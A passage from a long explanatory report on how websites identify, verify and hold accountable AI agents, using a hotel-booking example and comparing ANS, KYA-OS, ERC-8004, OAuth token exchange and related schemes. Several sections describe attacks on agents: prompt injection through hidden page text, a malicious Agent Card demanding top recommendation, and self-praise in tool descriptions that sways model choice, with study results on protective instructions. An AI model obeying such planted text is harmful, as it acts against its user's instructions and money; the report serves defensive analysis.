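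ANS does not yet have wide support. The April 2026 draft was due to expire in October, and the Linux Foundation took in the project on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). Courtney works at GoDaddy, which sells domains and would benefit if every agent needed one. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* discusses this commercial interest across the domain industry and notes that several DNS-based proposals are competing.

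### Credentials that the agent carries

Courier could instead collect attestations from organisations that have checked it and show them to each hotel. This approach relies on two existing standards. A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its holder controls, and software can use it to look up the holder's public keys. A verifiable credential is an attestation in a standard format, signed by an issuer. For example, a business register could sign this one, shown here in simplified form:

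```
{
  "issuer": "did:web:business-register.example",
  "validUntil": "2027-12-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:courier.example",
    "legalName": "Courier Travel Ltd"
  }
}
```

The hotel checks the register's signature and, as with an SD-Card, has the agent sign something with Courier's key to rule out a copy. The hotel now has a company name and knows who vouches for it.

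KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) applies these standards to agents. The identity-checking company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards body, in March 2026. KYA-OS identifies agents and can also record a user's permission as a delegation credential, which is a signed statement with explicit limits. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) defines three levels of support. Level 1 works with ordinary logins and tokens. Level 2 adds full DID checks, delegation credentials and revocation, so a company can support KYA-OS at level 1 without being able to revoke anything. Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's identity over its lifetime.

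The foundation's claim that recipients can verify agents across organisations without earlier coordination is true only of the signature. Courier could create a new DID, call it "European Travel Authority" and sign a favourable statement about itself, so the hotel needs to know which issuers to trust. *AI Identity* similarly notes that, despite the word "decentralised", somebody has to coordinate the registries of DID methods, the rules about trusted issuers and the revocation lists. The cost and quality of the checks depend on the issuer, who can normally also revoke the credential.

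### An open register on Ethereum

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that many independent computers maintain together. Developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. To register its agent, Courier would send a transaction to a program called the identity registry. The transaction would contain the web address of a file that describes the agent and can link to Courier's Agent Card. The program would then create a numbered digital token that belongs to Courier's blockchain account, and the number would become part of the agent's identifier.

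Nobody reviews the entry, and Courier pays only the network's transaction fee. An impostor can therefore register "Courier Booking Agent" with Courier's logo and a link to its real website. Courier can optionally confirm its registration by placing a file on its domain, but the hotel then relies on the domain again to verify Courier's identity.

ERC-8004 has two further registries meant to make up for the lack of review, one for customers' feedback and one for results from independent validators. An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but can open many other accounts and rate it from those. *AI Identity* describes this kind of fraud, in which one operator could run hundreds of copies of an agent to inflate its standing in a reputation system without having to recruit human accomplices.

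The standard does not let anyone delete another account's entry. Courier can edit its file or mark the agent inactive, but the earlier record remains on the blockchain. The token is also transferable, so a fraudster could buy an agent with a good record and inherit its feedback.

| Scheme | Who checks what | Cost to the operator | Who can remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's list | Cloudflare checks identification and conduct | An application, with no published fee | Cloudflare |
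| ANS | A registration authority checks control of the domain | Certificates, DNS records and a new registration for each version | The registration authority, though the history stays in the log |
| KYA-OS | Each issuer checks what its credential states | Depends on the issuer | The issuer, from level 2 |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody, unless validators choose to | A transaction fee | Nobody, though the owner can mark it inactive |

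A hotel that mainly wants to keep out badly behaved bots benefits most from Cloudflare's list. If it may have to recover €900 for an unused suite, it needs a credential or an extended ANS registration that includes a company's name, and it needs to know who checked that name.

### What nobody checks

*AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, concludes that current mechanisms authenticate an agent's container (the token, certificate or signed card) but not its content (the AI model, the instructions that shape its behaviour, and what it is about to do). If Courier switched to a cheaper, less reliable model, all its certificates would remain valid.

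ANS deals with part of this problem. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Their rules require the supplier to register the change as a new version. But the monitoring service compares only the supplier's DNS records and published card with the log, so it wouldn't detect an unregistered change to the model.

A stronger approach is to tie the identity to the model itself. *AI Identity* describes a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document, so that a different model would not match. The hotel still can't see which model produced the request. Courier could show this by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which code is running. Other tools can record how a developer trained a model and what changed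 afterwards.

None of this shows that the agent is still working for the user. Suppose a review on a travel site contains hidden text telling agents to book the most expensive room, an attack known as prompt injection. If Courier's agent follows that instruction, the right code is still running on the right model with the right key. One partial remedy in *AI Identity* is "behavioural contracts", machine-checkable rules that software enforces while the agent runs. A rule against exceeding the user's budget would stop the €900 booking, but an agent that followed every rule while pursuing the wrong goal would still pass. *AI Identity* leaves open whether cryptography can ever prove an agent's intent.

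When an agent books a hotel room, its declaration may not have to identify the user. The hotel needs to know what the user permitted, which is much easier to prove than the user's identity.

### A token for both the user and the agent

The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password or access token. A service that receives the agent's requests then can't tell the agent from the person. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, gives the example of an employee's agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because a web page told it to. In the log, this looks like a legitimate export by the employee. Darinor recommends OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693, published by the IETF in January 2020), which can identify the user and the agent as separate parties in one token.

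Suppose the user has an account with login.example, a login service that hotel.example accepts. The exchange could work like this:

1. The user signs in to login.example and allows Courier to book a room for up to €300. Courier receives a token that represents the user.
2. Once the agent has found a room, it sends login.example the user's token and a second token that represents the agent. It also names hotel.example as the place where it wants to use the result.
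3. The login service checks both tokens and the user's permission, then signs a new token.
4. The agent includes the new token in its booking request.

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "sub": "guest-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://courier.example/bot" },
  "scope": "book-room",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel-booking",
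    "max_total": "300.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }],
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for the user. The hotel checks the login service's signature and confirms that the token is meant for hotel.example (`aud`) and hasn't passed its five-minute limit. It can then record that Courier's agent booked a room for guest 4821. If the agent misbehaves, the login service can withdraw the agent's permission without locking the user out.

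The hotel has to check that the token contains the `act` claim, because RFC 8693 also allows tokens without it. A token without `act` lets the agent impersonate the user, which Darinor wanted to avoid.

The price limit comes from a later OAuth extension, RFC 9396. An ordinary scope such as `book-room` would permit both a €250 room and the €900 suite. With the limit in the token, the hotel's software can refuse the suite if it understands the `hotel-booking` format. The hotel and the login service have to agree on that format themselves because OAuth has no standard vocabulary for what agents may do.

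Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. The DPoP standard prevents this by tying the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request.

The agent may also need permission when the user isn't online. If the only suitable room costs €320, the agent can ask the login service to send an approval request to the user's phone. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has standardised this method as CIBA. *AI Identity* objects that CIBA can't keep up with agents that act thousands of times a day, but it seems practical for a single hotel booking.

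The hotel can't tell from a token whether someone has hijacked the agent, as long as the agent stays within its limits. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, therefore recommends that recipients set their own limits. The hotel could cap what any agent may spend, ask the guest to confirm a non-refundable booking, and send the guest a receipt.

### When one agent passes the task to another

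If the user gives the whole holiday to the planner at trips.example, which then asks Courier to book the hotel, the token needs to record two agents:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "https://courier.example/bot",
  "act": { "sub": "https://trips.example/planner" }
}
```

Courier's agent comes first because it is making the request. RFC 8693 treats the planner's entry as information only, and the hotel may not use it to decide on access. The entry also has no signature from trips.example, so the hotel relies on the login service for the delegation history.

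Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received. If the user allows the planner €1,200 for the holiday and the planner allows Courier €300 for the hotel, Courier shouldn't be able to raise its own limit to €900. *AI Identity* gives two reasons services can't yet enforce this reliably. No widely deployed token contains a chain of delegation that a recipient can verify cryptographically, and services have no shared way to compare permissions.

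Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, also consider token exchange best suited to a single handover. In their example, a financial planning agent creates a market research agent and a tax agent. If the tax agent opens a client's data without permission, the OAuth record may not show whether the planning agent or the user is at fault. They propose giving every agent its own DID and using credentials to link each agent to the one that created it. KYA-OS's delegation credentials could serve a similar purpose. The user would sign a permission for the planner, the planner would sign a narrower one for Courier, and the hotel could check both signatures itself. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard for such chains as of April 2026.

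### What Visa adds for payments

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for agents that shop with a payment card. It uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. Visa approves the agents that take part, and merchants can check their signatures against the keys the agents have registered with Visa.

The signature also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The hotel can let a browsing agent see prices and save its stricter checks for the payment. The agent can send information with the signed request to help the hotel recognise an existing customer, as well as payment details in the form the hotel's checkout needs. A one-time value connects these messages to the signed request, so an attacker can't attach one customer's payment details to another agent's visit.

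This may be more useful to the hotel than the operator's legal name, since most hotels care more about getting paid than about who runs the agent. But the agent signs these messages, not the user, so they show only that an approved agent asked for the €900 suite. The hotel still has to rely on the operator's claim that the user wanted it.

### One bad customer behind a shared agent

Courier may have 50,000 customers, and one of them may use it to make bookings with stolen cards. As with Amazon's shared key, the signature doesn't identify that customer, so the hotel can either tolerate the fraud or block all Courier customers. Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials as one remedy.

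Cloudflare returned to the problem on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, which argues that servers detect only the intermediary and not the user. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the post rests on an "Intermediation Principle", under which users and sites keep the same business relationship and security duties when an agent comes between them. A site should be able to recognise a user, serve them and hold them accountable as if they had visited in person. The post mainly concerns agents that run on a company's servers and deals only briefly with those on a user's own computer.

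Cloudflare's immediate answer is the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The hotel could block the customer with the stolen cards and keep accepting Courier's other bookings. Cloudflare first introduced Hashed User IDs to fight fraudulent accounts. Each is specific to one domain, so a guest has different identifiers at hotel.example and pension.example. Because the identifier stands for an account, it probably helps less at hotels where guests book without logging in.

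For the longer term, Cloudflare proposes a four-level scale of user identity and a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, whose members it hasn't named, that will take the work to standards bodies. Rijo also points out that Cloudflare predicts agents may soon outnumber human visitors but gives no figure for current agent traffic. The 14 problems listed in the post mostly concern harm to websites, which are Cloudflare's customers, with less about what users might lose.

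### What identifiers reveal about the user

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) is particularly concerned that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent will let different services link one person's activities. A request from an agent can reveal more than a page visit. Someone might tell an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs to know all of that, but standards for passing on a user's intent and authority could spread it across several companies.

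Flanagan's objection is strong because a recipient often doesn't need the user's identity. As she notes, an agent can prove that it has authority for an action without revealing who granted it. The hotel in Porto will learn its guest's name at check-in anyway, and the nineteen other hotels whose prices the agent compared don't need it.

Identifiers that differ from site to site limit this kind of linking. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID works this way, and a login service can do the same with tokens that identify the user as `guest-4821` at one hotel and `guest-9057` at another. The protection fails if the request also contains something that stays the same across sites, such as an email address or an identical hash of it. Cloudflare is also experimenting with a `Forwarded` header to tell sites about the end user. That header usually carries the user's IP address, which is the same at every site,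 so it could undo much of the Hashed User ID's protection.

Separate identifiers don't hide the user from the company that issues them. In the token exchange, the agent tells login.example which hotel it is about to visit, so the login service can build a list of the user's trips. Cloudflare handles traffic for many sites, so it could also connect visits that the sites can't. Credentials that the agent carries can keep the issuer from learning about each visit, because the hotel can check the issuer's signature without asking the issuer about that guest.

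A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting the agent prove a statement such as "my user has allowed me to spend €300" without revealing anything else. Well-designed proofs also prevent two hotels from telling that they are dealing with the same user. But *AI Identity* warns that the checks leave a record of when someone sought a proof and from whom, and that over many requests this record can reveal a lot about what an organisation's agents do.

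When people run an agent for themselves, identifying the operator also identifies the user. If they register the agent with ANS under a personal domain, the public log permanently keeps the agent's history. An entry on Ethereum is equally permanent. These registries suit companies like Courier, which want customers to find them, much better than a private person running a booking agent on a home computer.

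*AI Identity* found no framework that fully reconciles privacy with investigation, because investigators need to connect events that privacy protections are meant to keep separate. In 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed having a trusted intermediary hold the user's real name, which is a reasonable compromise for hotel bookings. Courier or the login service could be the intermediary, and the hotel would see only an identifier that works on its own site.

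## Finding false, copied and missing declarations

A declaration can let a recipient down in five ways, and a check that catches one failure often misses the others.

| What is wrong | What the recipient sees | What can catch it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declaration | An ordinary browser | Odd behaviour or traces of automation, sometimes | IP and signature checks, which need a name to test |
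| A copied name | Courier's name on someone else's request | An IP check or a signature check | A check of the name alone |
| A look-alike name or domain | A valid signature from courier-bookings.example | A comparison with known domains, or proof of the company | A signature check |
| False capabilities | Courier's genuine, signed Agent Card | Results of earlier jobs | A signature check |
| A hijacked agent | A genuine, signed request | Limits on what any agent may do | IP and signature checks |

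Copied names, look-alikes and false capability claims are forms of spoofing. Missing declarations and hijacking are not, because an undeclared agent doesn't claim to be another agent and a hijacked agent's declaration is true.

### Agents that send no declaration

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025.

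| What the index found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
| A stable User-Agent string and published IP ranges | 7 |
| A User-Agent string like Chrome's and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

So at most nine of the agents had a documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

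Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, demos and correspondence and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers have documented. Thirteen of the 30 automate work inside companies, and their makers generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. The figure for signing is already out of date. Google and Meta now sign some requests, and Fingerprint's *From bots to agents*, a vendor's page, lists Manus, another agent in the index, among those whose signatures it can check.

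hotel.example has no name to look up for an undeclared agent, so it can only examine the browser and its behaviour. Castle analysed Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a modified Chromium browser, and found that small side effects in the pages it visits can sometimes reveal it. The developer could remove these traces in the next version. Behaviour such as filling in a long form in half a second can also reveal an agent, but one that makes a single booking at a normal pace looks much like a guest.

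Loosemore expects some agents to work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Checking declarations will not find these agents.

### Copied names

Copied names are easier to catch, because the real operator can publish evidence that an impostor can't match. According to PPC Land, the security company GreyNoise collected requests from its sensors across the internet between 28 July and 23 August 2026. It grouped them by a fingerprint that depends on the software making the request. Requests using six AI crawler names, belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, had the same fingerprint and came from the same 824 addresses. GreyNoise found none of those addresses on the companies' published lists.

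The impostors copied ClaudeBot's User-Agent string exactly, so a rule based on the string would have treated them as the real crawler. But under the six names they never requested robots.txt, which was the real ClaudeBot's most frequent request, at 12% of its traffic. Instead, they looked for files that contain passwords and access keys. GreyNoise didn't establish who ran the scanners or whether any website handed over such a file.

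Some impostors used names that no real crawler sends. GreyNoise recorded 263,849 sessions that used the name Google-Extended, which is only meant for rules in robots.txt. A site can reject those requests without checking an IP address or a signature.

GreyNoise sells security data, so it benefits from concern about impostors, but it published the full list of addresses and others can repeat the comparison. The figures in DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* are harder to check because the report doesn't explain how DataDome decided which requests were false. DataDome also sells protection against such requests. It analysed traffic to its own customers in early 2026 and counted 16.4 million false requests in the name of Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million in the name of ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, but even that was just under 2.4% of the requests in its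 name.

DataDome also sent requests under an AI assistant's name to 698,214 websites, according to PPC Land, and 79.7% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged them. A site that admits every visitor would have admitted the same request under any name, so DataDome overstates the result when it calls a false name "effectively a free pass" at most sites. A copied name matters most at sites that give a particular bot something other visitors don't get, such as pages behind a paywall or an exemption from rate limits.

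### A thousand requests from "CourierBot"

Suppose hotel.example receives 1,000 requests with CourierBot in the User-Agent string, 900 from Courier and 100 from impostors. This 10% impostor rate is about four times the rate that DataDome reported for PerplexityBot.

Of Courier's 900 genuine requests, 870 come from addresses on its published list. The other 30 come from servers that Courier added after the hotel last fetched the list. Five of the false requests also come from listed addresses, because Courier rents servers from a cloud company and the impostor rents one in the same address range. Courier's newer software signed 810 of the genuine requests, and its older software sent the other 90 unsigned. One false request has a copied signature that hasn't expired.

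| Check | Genuine requests let through | False requests let through | Genuine requests turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Name and IP address | 870 | 5 | 30 |
| Name and signature | 810 | 1 | 90 |

About one in ten requests that the name check admits is false. The IP check reduces this to about one in 175, and the signature check to about one in 811. But the signature check rejects 90 real requests from Courier, which may hurt the hotel more than the four extra false requests that the IP check admits.

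The hotel could admit any request that passes either the IP check or the signature check. If Courier signed 27 of the 30 requests from unlisted addresses, this rule would let through 897 genuine requests and six false ones. That would be sensible for a page of room prices, but for a booking the hotel could require a signature and ask visitors without one to confirm by email.

Outdated address lists can cause far more trouble than in this example. In August 2026 Apple added 4,656 addresses for its crawler in one update, and sites still using the old list were missing two thirds of the new one, according to PPC Land.

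The hotel's checks would not find undeclared agents, since those aren't among the 1,000 requests. If a malicious web page had hijacked ten of Courier's own agents, their requests would pass like the other genuine ones.

### Look-alike names and domains

Software that compares complete domain names won't confuse a request from courier-bookings.example with one from courier.example, even though the first can carry a valid signature. But a person who approves a new domain by eye, or an AI model that reads the name, might mistakenly assume that the two belong together.

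Some look-alikes replace a letter with an almost identical one from another alphabet. Software can catch these by converting similar characters to a standard form before comparing the names. This method doesn't work for courier-bookings.example, which contains only ordinary letters and might really belong to Courier. To check, the hotel would need a link from courier.example to the new domain, or a third party's statement of which company controls the new domain.

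### Misleading Agent Cards

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) tested ten kinds of card manipulation, including deceptive addresses and disguised letters. They first looked for real Agent Cards at 36.1 million domains and found only 310 valid ones. Two people read every card independently, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to emc2ai.io, and its description included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools.

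Too few cards are online to predict from this count how common deception will be if A2A becomes popular. The two readers also judged only the text, so they would have labeled a modest, well-written card benign even if its agent didn't work.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then chose 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation. Some versions contained instructions to the AI model reading the card, while others contained exaggerated claims, skills that didn't fit the agent's purpose, or padding to hide a suspicious passage. Nine AI models judged the altered cards and the originals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 33.7%. Of another 260 deceptive cards, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch, GPT-5.5 caught 92.3% and Mistral Nemo caught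 25.8%.

The models did less well on the 310 real cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had judged suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 benign cards, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged almost half of the benign cards. Since most cards are benign, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A client that rejected every flagged card would lose many honest suppliers.

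A signature check can't catch a misleading card that the provider signed, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out. An AI judge can notice an unlikely skill, such as cryptocurrency transfers by a weather agent, but not a false one that sounds normal, such as flight bookings by a travel company. To detect the second kind, trips.example would need a trial booking or reports from earlier customers.

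### How self-praise wins work

A card can mislead a client without listing a false skill. When several agents or tools can do a job, an AI model usually chooses between them by reading their descriptions, and experiments have shown that empty praise in a description can change its choice.

In the best-known experiment, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025) gave a model a task and two tools that worked identically, then edited the description of one. They ran 258 tasks with the tools listed in both orders, because models often favour the first. One edit added that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and should be used whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. When the researchers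 combined several edits, including a usage example and the words "Trusted by OpenAI", both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight more models: GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, BitAgent-8B, Hammer2.1-7B, ToolACE-2-8B, watt-tool-8B and xLAM-2-8B-FC-R. The added sentence worked on all of them, and it worked best on o4-mini, even though that model reasons before it answers.

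That experiment used MCP-style tool descriptions. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one with A2A Agent Cards. They added a rival card to a list of agents and asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose an agent for each of 106 flight-booking tasks. When they pasted the same description into the rival card three times, the models chose it in 89.6% of cases on average. When one description was positive and the other negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time, which is unsurprising because a person would also avoid an agent with a negative description. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. Qiao and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the cards, so position may account for part of these results.

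*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful follow-up. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, showed the tools in both orders, and tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The praise consisted of phrases such as "world-class" and contained no facts. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as one superlative. An honest provider that states precise facts may therefore be chosen less often than a rival that praises its own tool.

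Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. One task was to email 120 people, but the praised tool allowed only three recipients. Across tasks with numerical limits, praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. When the limit was a region or language, neither model chose the inadequate tool. Wang drew this distinction between types of limit after seeing the data. Wang also describes the main results as provisional until independent raters have checked the wording of the praise.

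An earlier exploratory test by Wang included DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two small models. All five preferred sales language to a neutral description, Claude the least and DeepSeek the most. A warning in the models' instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude. A "Sponsored" label reduced the preference for sales language in every model except DeepSeek.

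*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026, changing one part of a tool's listing at a time. It didn't test praise. The models tended to choose a tool more often when its description explained its inputs or results, but the names and arrangement of the inputs mattered more. When an email tool's address field was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the tool's share of choices against another that did the same thing fell to between 1% and 10%. This result applies to MCP tools but not to A2A skills, which have no such list of input fields.

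Li and colleagues also found a limit to these preferences. When a request asked to copy someone in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Models can evidently match a tool to a task when the listing shows a clear, relevant difference.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. But trips.example can reduce the risk whichever model it uses. It can shuffle the list of agents before each choice, remove praise from descriptions before its model reads them, and put limits such as price and party size into separate fields. In Wang's test, separate fields without sales text raised nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from weakening the praise, since nano already chose correctly 84% of the time with ordinary descriptions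 that contained no praise.

These changes make descriptions easier to compare, but the descriptions can still be false. Faghih and colleagues suggest also giving models a record of how a tool has performed for others, collected by a trusted third party or agreed among many participants. This could expose an agent that claims to book flights but never does, as long as its owner can't fill the record with reports from invented customers.

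### Hijacked agents with valid signatures

When hidden text on a web page hijacks Courier's agent, Courier's software still signs the agent's requests with the right key and sends them from a listed address, so every identity check passes.

Qiao and colleagues measured how easily this can happen to a simple agent. They asked the agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction, and ran each version 50 times. The instruction told the agent either to behave differently, for example by imitating a duck, or to take on a new role, such as a sports analyst. They then tried four kinds of protective instructions.

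| Protective instructions | Agent changed its behaviour | Agent changed its role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| What not to do | 100% | 94% |
| What not to do, and how to respond instead | 4% | 0% |
| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |

Telling the agent what to do instead protected it far better than a prohibition or a warning. These were crude attacks on one basic agent, though, and an attacker who knew about the protective instructions could write something more persuasive. Commercial agents have had the same weakness. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents in their index, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon. In 2025, researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as a command.

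The hotel can't see the page that hijacked the agent and doesn't know what instructions Courier gave the agent. Kasada's *AI, agents, and the trust gap* argues that a recipient shouldn't rely on those instructions anyway, since an attacker can override them and a model can make mistakes. Kasada sells website protection, but the experiment above supports its point.

The hotel must therefore fall back on spending limits, either its own or those in the agent's token. Loosemore adds that a recipient's own limits work even for agents that present no evidence of identity.

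Limits catch only requests that exceed them. If the hidden text came from a rival hotel and directed the agent to a poor room there for €290, the booking would be within the user's permission and would look normal to the rival's software. Courier is more likely to notice, because it can record which pages its agent read and compare the booking with the user's request. The user could also notice if the agent asked for confirmation and showed the alternatives.

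### Verified agents that a site doesn't want

A recipient may not want to admit an agent even when its declaration is true and nobody has hijacked it. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) argues that the identity layer now being built will help websites identify visitors but not decide whether to admit them.

An agent's identity doesn't show what it intends to do. Akamai's *Agentic AI Is Here* gives the example of an AI agent that books a restaurant table for a customer, which most restaurants would welcome. The same agent then books all the tables within seconds, so nobody else can get one. Its identity is the same in both cases. Akamai concludes that sorting bots into verified and unverified is no longer enough, and that bot management products must also detect intent. TechRadar's *From crawlers to AI agents* likewise advises security teams to ask why traffic comes rather than what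 it is.

Akamai sells bot management, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is sound for signatures. Akamai says that Web Bot Auth verifies where a request came from but does not define trust, and the protocol's designers claim no more for it. Sites also differ in what they consider unwanted, so no certificate could settle that question for all of them. Kasada notes that one business may let agents use its product search while another blocks them from the same function.

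A restaurant can't observe the intent behind a booking. The first booking by someone who wants every table looks like a booking by someone who wants dinner. An agent's stated purpose is only another self-declaration. The restaurant has to infer the purpose from a series of requests, so it needs to know which requests belong together.

A stable name helps a restaurant link bookings made by the same agent. If forty bookings have signatures from the same domain, the restaurant can see the pattern and block the domain. If the agent instead changes its address and presents itself as Chrome each time, the restaurant may not connect the bookings, and blocking one address won't stop the next visit. The name doesn't reveal the agent's intent, but the restaurant can use it to keep a record of what the agent has done.

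If the diner and the person taking all the tables both use Courier, the restaurant can't block only one of them without an identifier for each account, such as the Hashed User ID that Rijo describes. It could also limit each phone number to two tables. This requires no declaration from the agent, but someone with twenty phone numbers could still book forty tables.

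## Tracing harm to someone who must answer for it

A restaurant that blocks an agent's domain may prevent the next forty false bookings, but it won't recover the money it lost on the tables that stood empty. To recover that money, it needs a person or company that is liable for what the agent did. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues argue for linking AI agents to the people or companies behind them, as licence plates and registers link a car to its driver. An agent isn't a legal entity, so an injured party has to find a person or company to hold responsible. If all agents were anonymous, one person could use hundreds of them to swing an online vote without facing the consequences. They also expect identification to make honest business easier. Passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's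 car when the ride-hailing company has checked the driver, and a hotel may be more willing to accept an agent if it knows who would compensate it for any harm. Courts could also use the link as evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular person.

For a declaration to deliver this after a harmful act, four things have to be true:

1. Evidence ties the act to the declaration.
2. The declaration leads to a legal person, human or company, that the injured party can find.
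3. That person has a legal duty to prevent the harm or pay for it.
4. The sanction costs the person more than the act earned.

### What the hotel's log proves

Suppose hotel.example receives an order from Courier's agent for the €900 non-refundable suite. Nobody arrives. The user tells the card company that the limit was €300 and gets the money back, so the hotel asks Courier to pay. Courier replies that its agent ordered a double room for €250.

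The hotel's log contains the order for the suite and a valid signature from Courier. How much this proves to a card company or a court depends on which parts of the request Courier signed.

| What the signature covers | What the hotel can prove | What Courier can still reply |
|---|---|---|
| Site name only | Someone with Courier's key signed a request to hotel.example | The agent only opened the home page, and someone attached that signature to an order |
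| Site name, method and path | Someone with the key signed a submission to the booking page | The order was for a double room |
| Method, full address and a digest of the content | Someone with the key signed this exact order | A thief had the key, or the user asked for the suite |

If the signature doesn't cover the content, the hotel could have attached a genuine signature to any order it liked. The hotel is a party to the dispute, so a court has no obvious reason to believe its log over Courier's. A signed digest of the content removes this doubt, because the hotel can't forge one without Courier's private key. The ChatGPT signatures that developers published in 2025 covered only the site name, method and path, so they would not have proved the price.

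The hotel also has to keep the signature headers, the order exactly as it arrived, and the public key as evidence. A tidied-up copy of the order from the booking database would give a different digest, and Courier may have removed the key from its directory by the time the dispute starts.

The hotel's saved copy of the key directory isn't enough to prove that the key was Courier's, because a dishonest hotel could generate a new pair of keys, sign an order for the suite itself, and claim that it had found the public key at courier.example. An independent, dated copy of Courier's directory would show whether the key was listed there, but Web Bot Auth doesn't require anyone to keep one. If Cloudflare checked the request when it arrived, its records would be better evidence than the hotel's.

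Even a perfect record of the order doesn't show what the user allowed. If the agent presented a token with a €300 limit, the hotel should have refused the suite and is probably at fault. If the token allowed €900, the user may be responsible. Without a token, the hotel can still prove what Courier's agent ordered, but Courier and the user have to argue over what the user's instructions were.

### Comparing records from several agents

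Courier will have its own log of what the user asked for, but Courier is also a party to the dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, note that an agent's record of itself can be useful and still be open to later denial. They give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

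Under their proposal, each party records its own part and attaches a shared identifier, so that an auditor can put the records together afterwards. They suggest four types of record. If the user gives the whole holiday to the planner at trips.example, which passes the hotel booking to Courier, the records might contain:

| Type of record | What it would contain here |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The user tells the planner to spend at most €300 on the hotel |
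| Delegation | The planner gives Courier permission to book a room, with a limit |
| Authorisation transition | Any later change, such as the user approving €320 |
| Action | The hotel's server receives an order for the €900 suite |

The delegation record could look like this, with field names that the draft treats as placeholders and a price limit added for the example:

```
{
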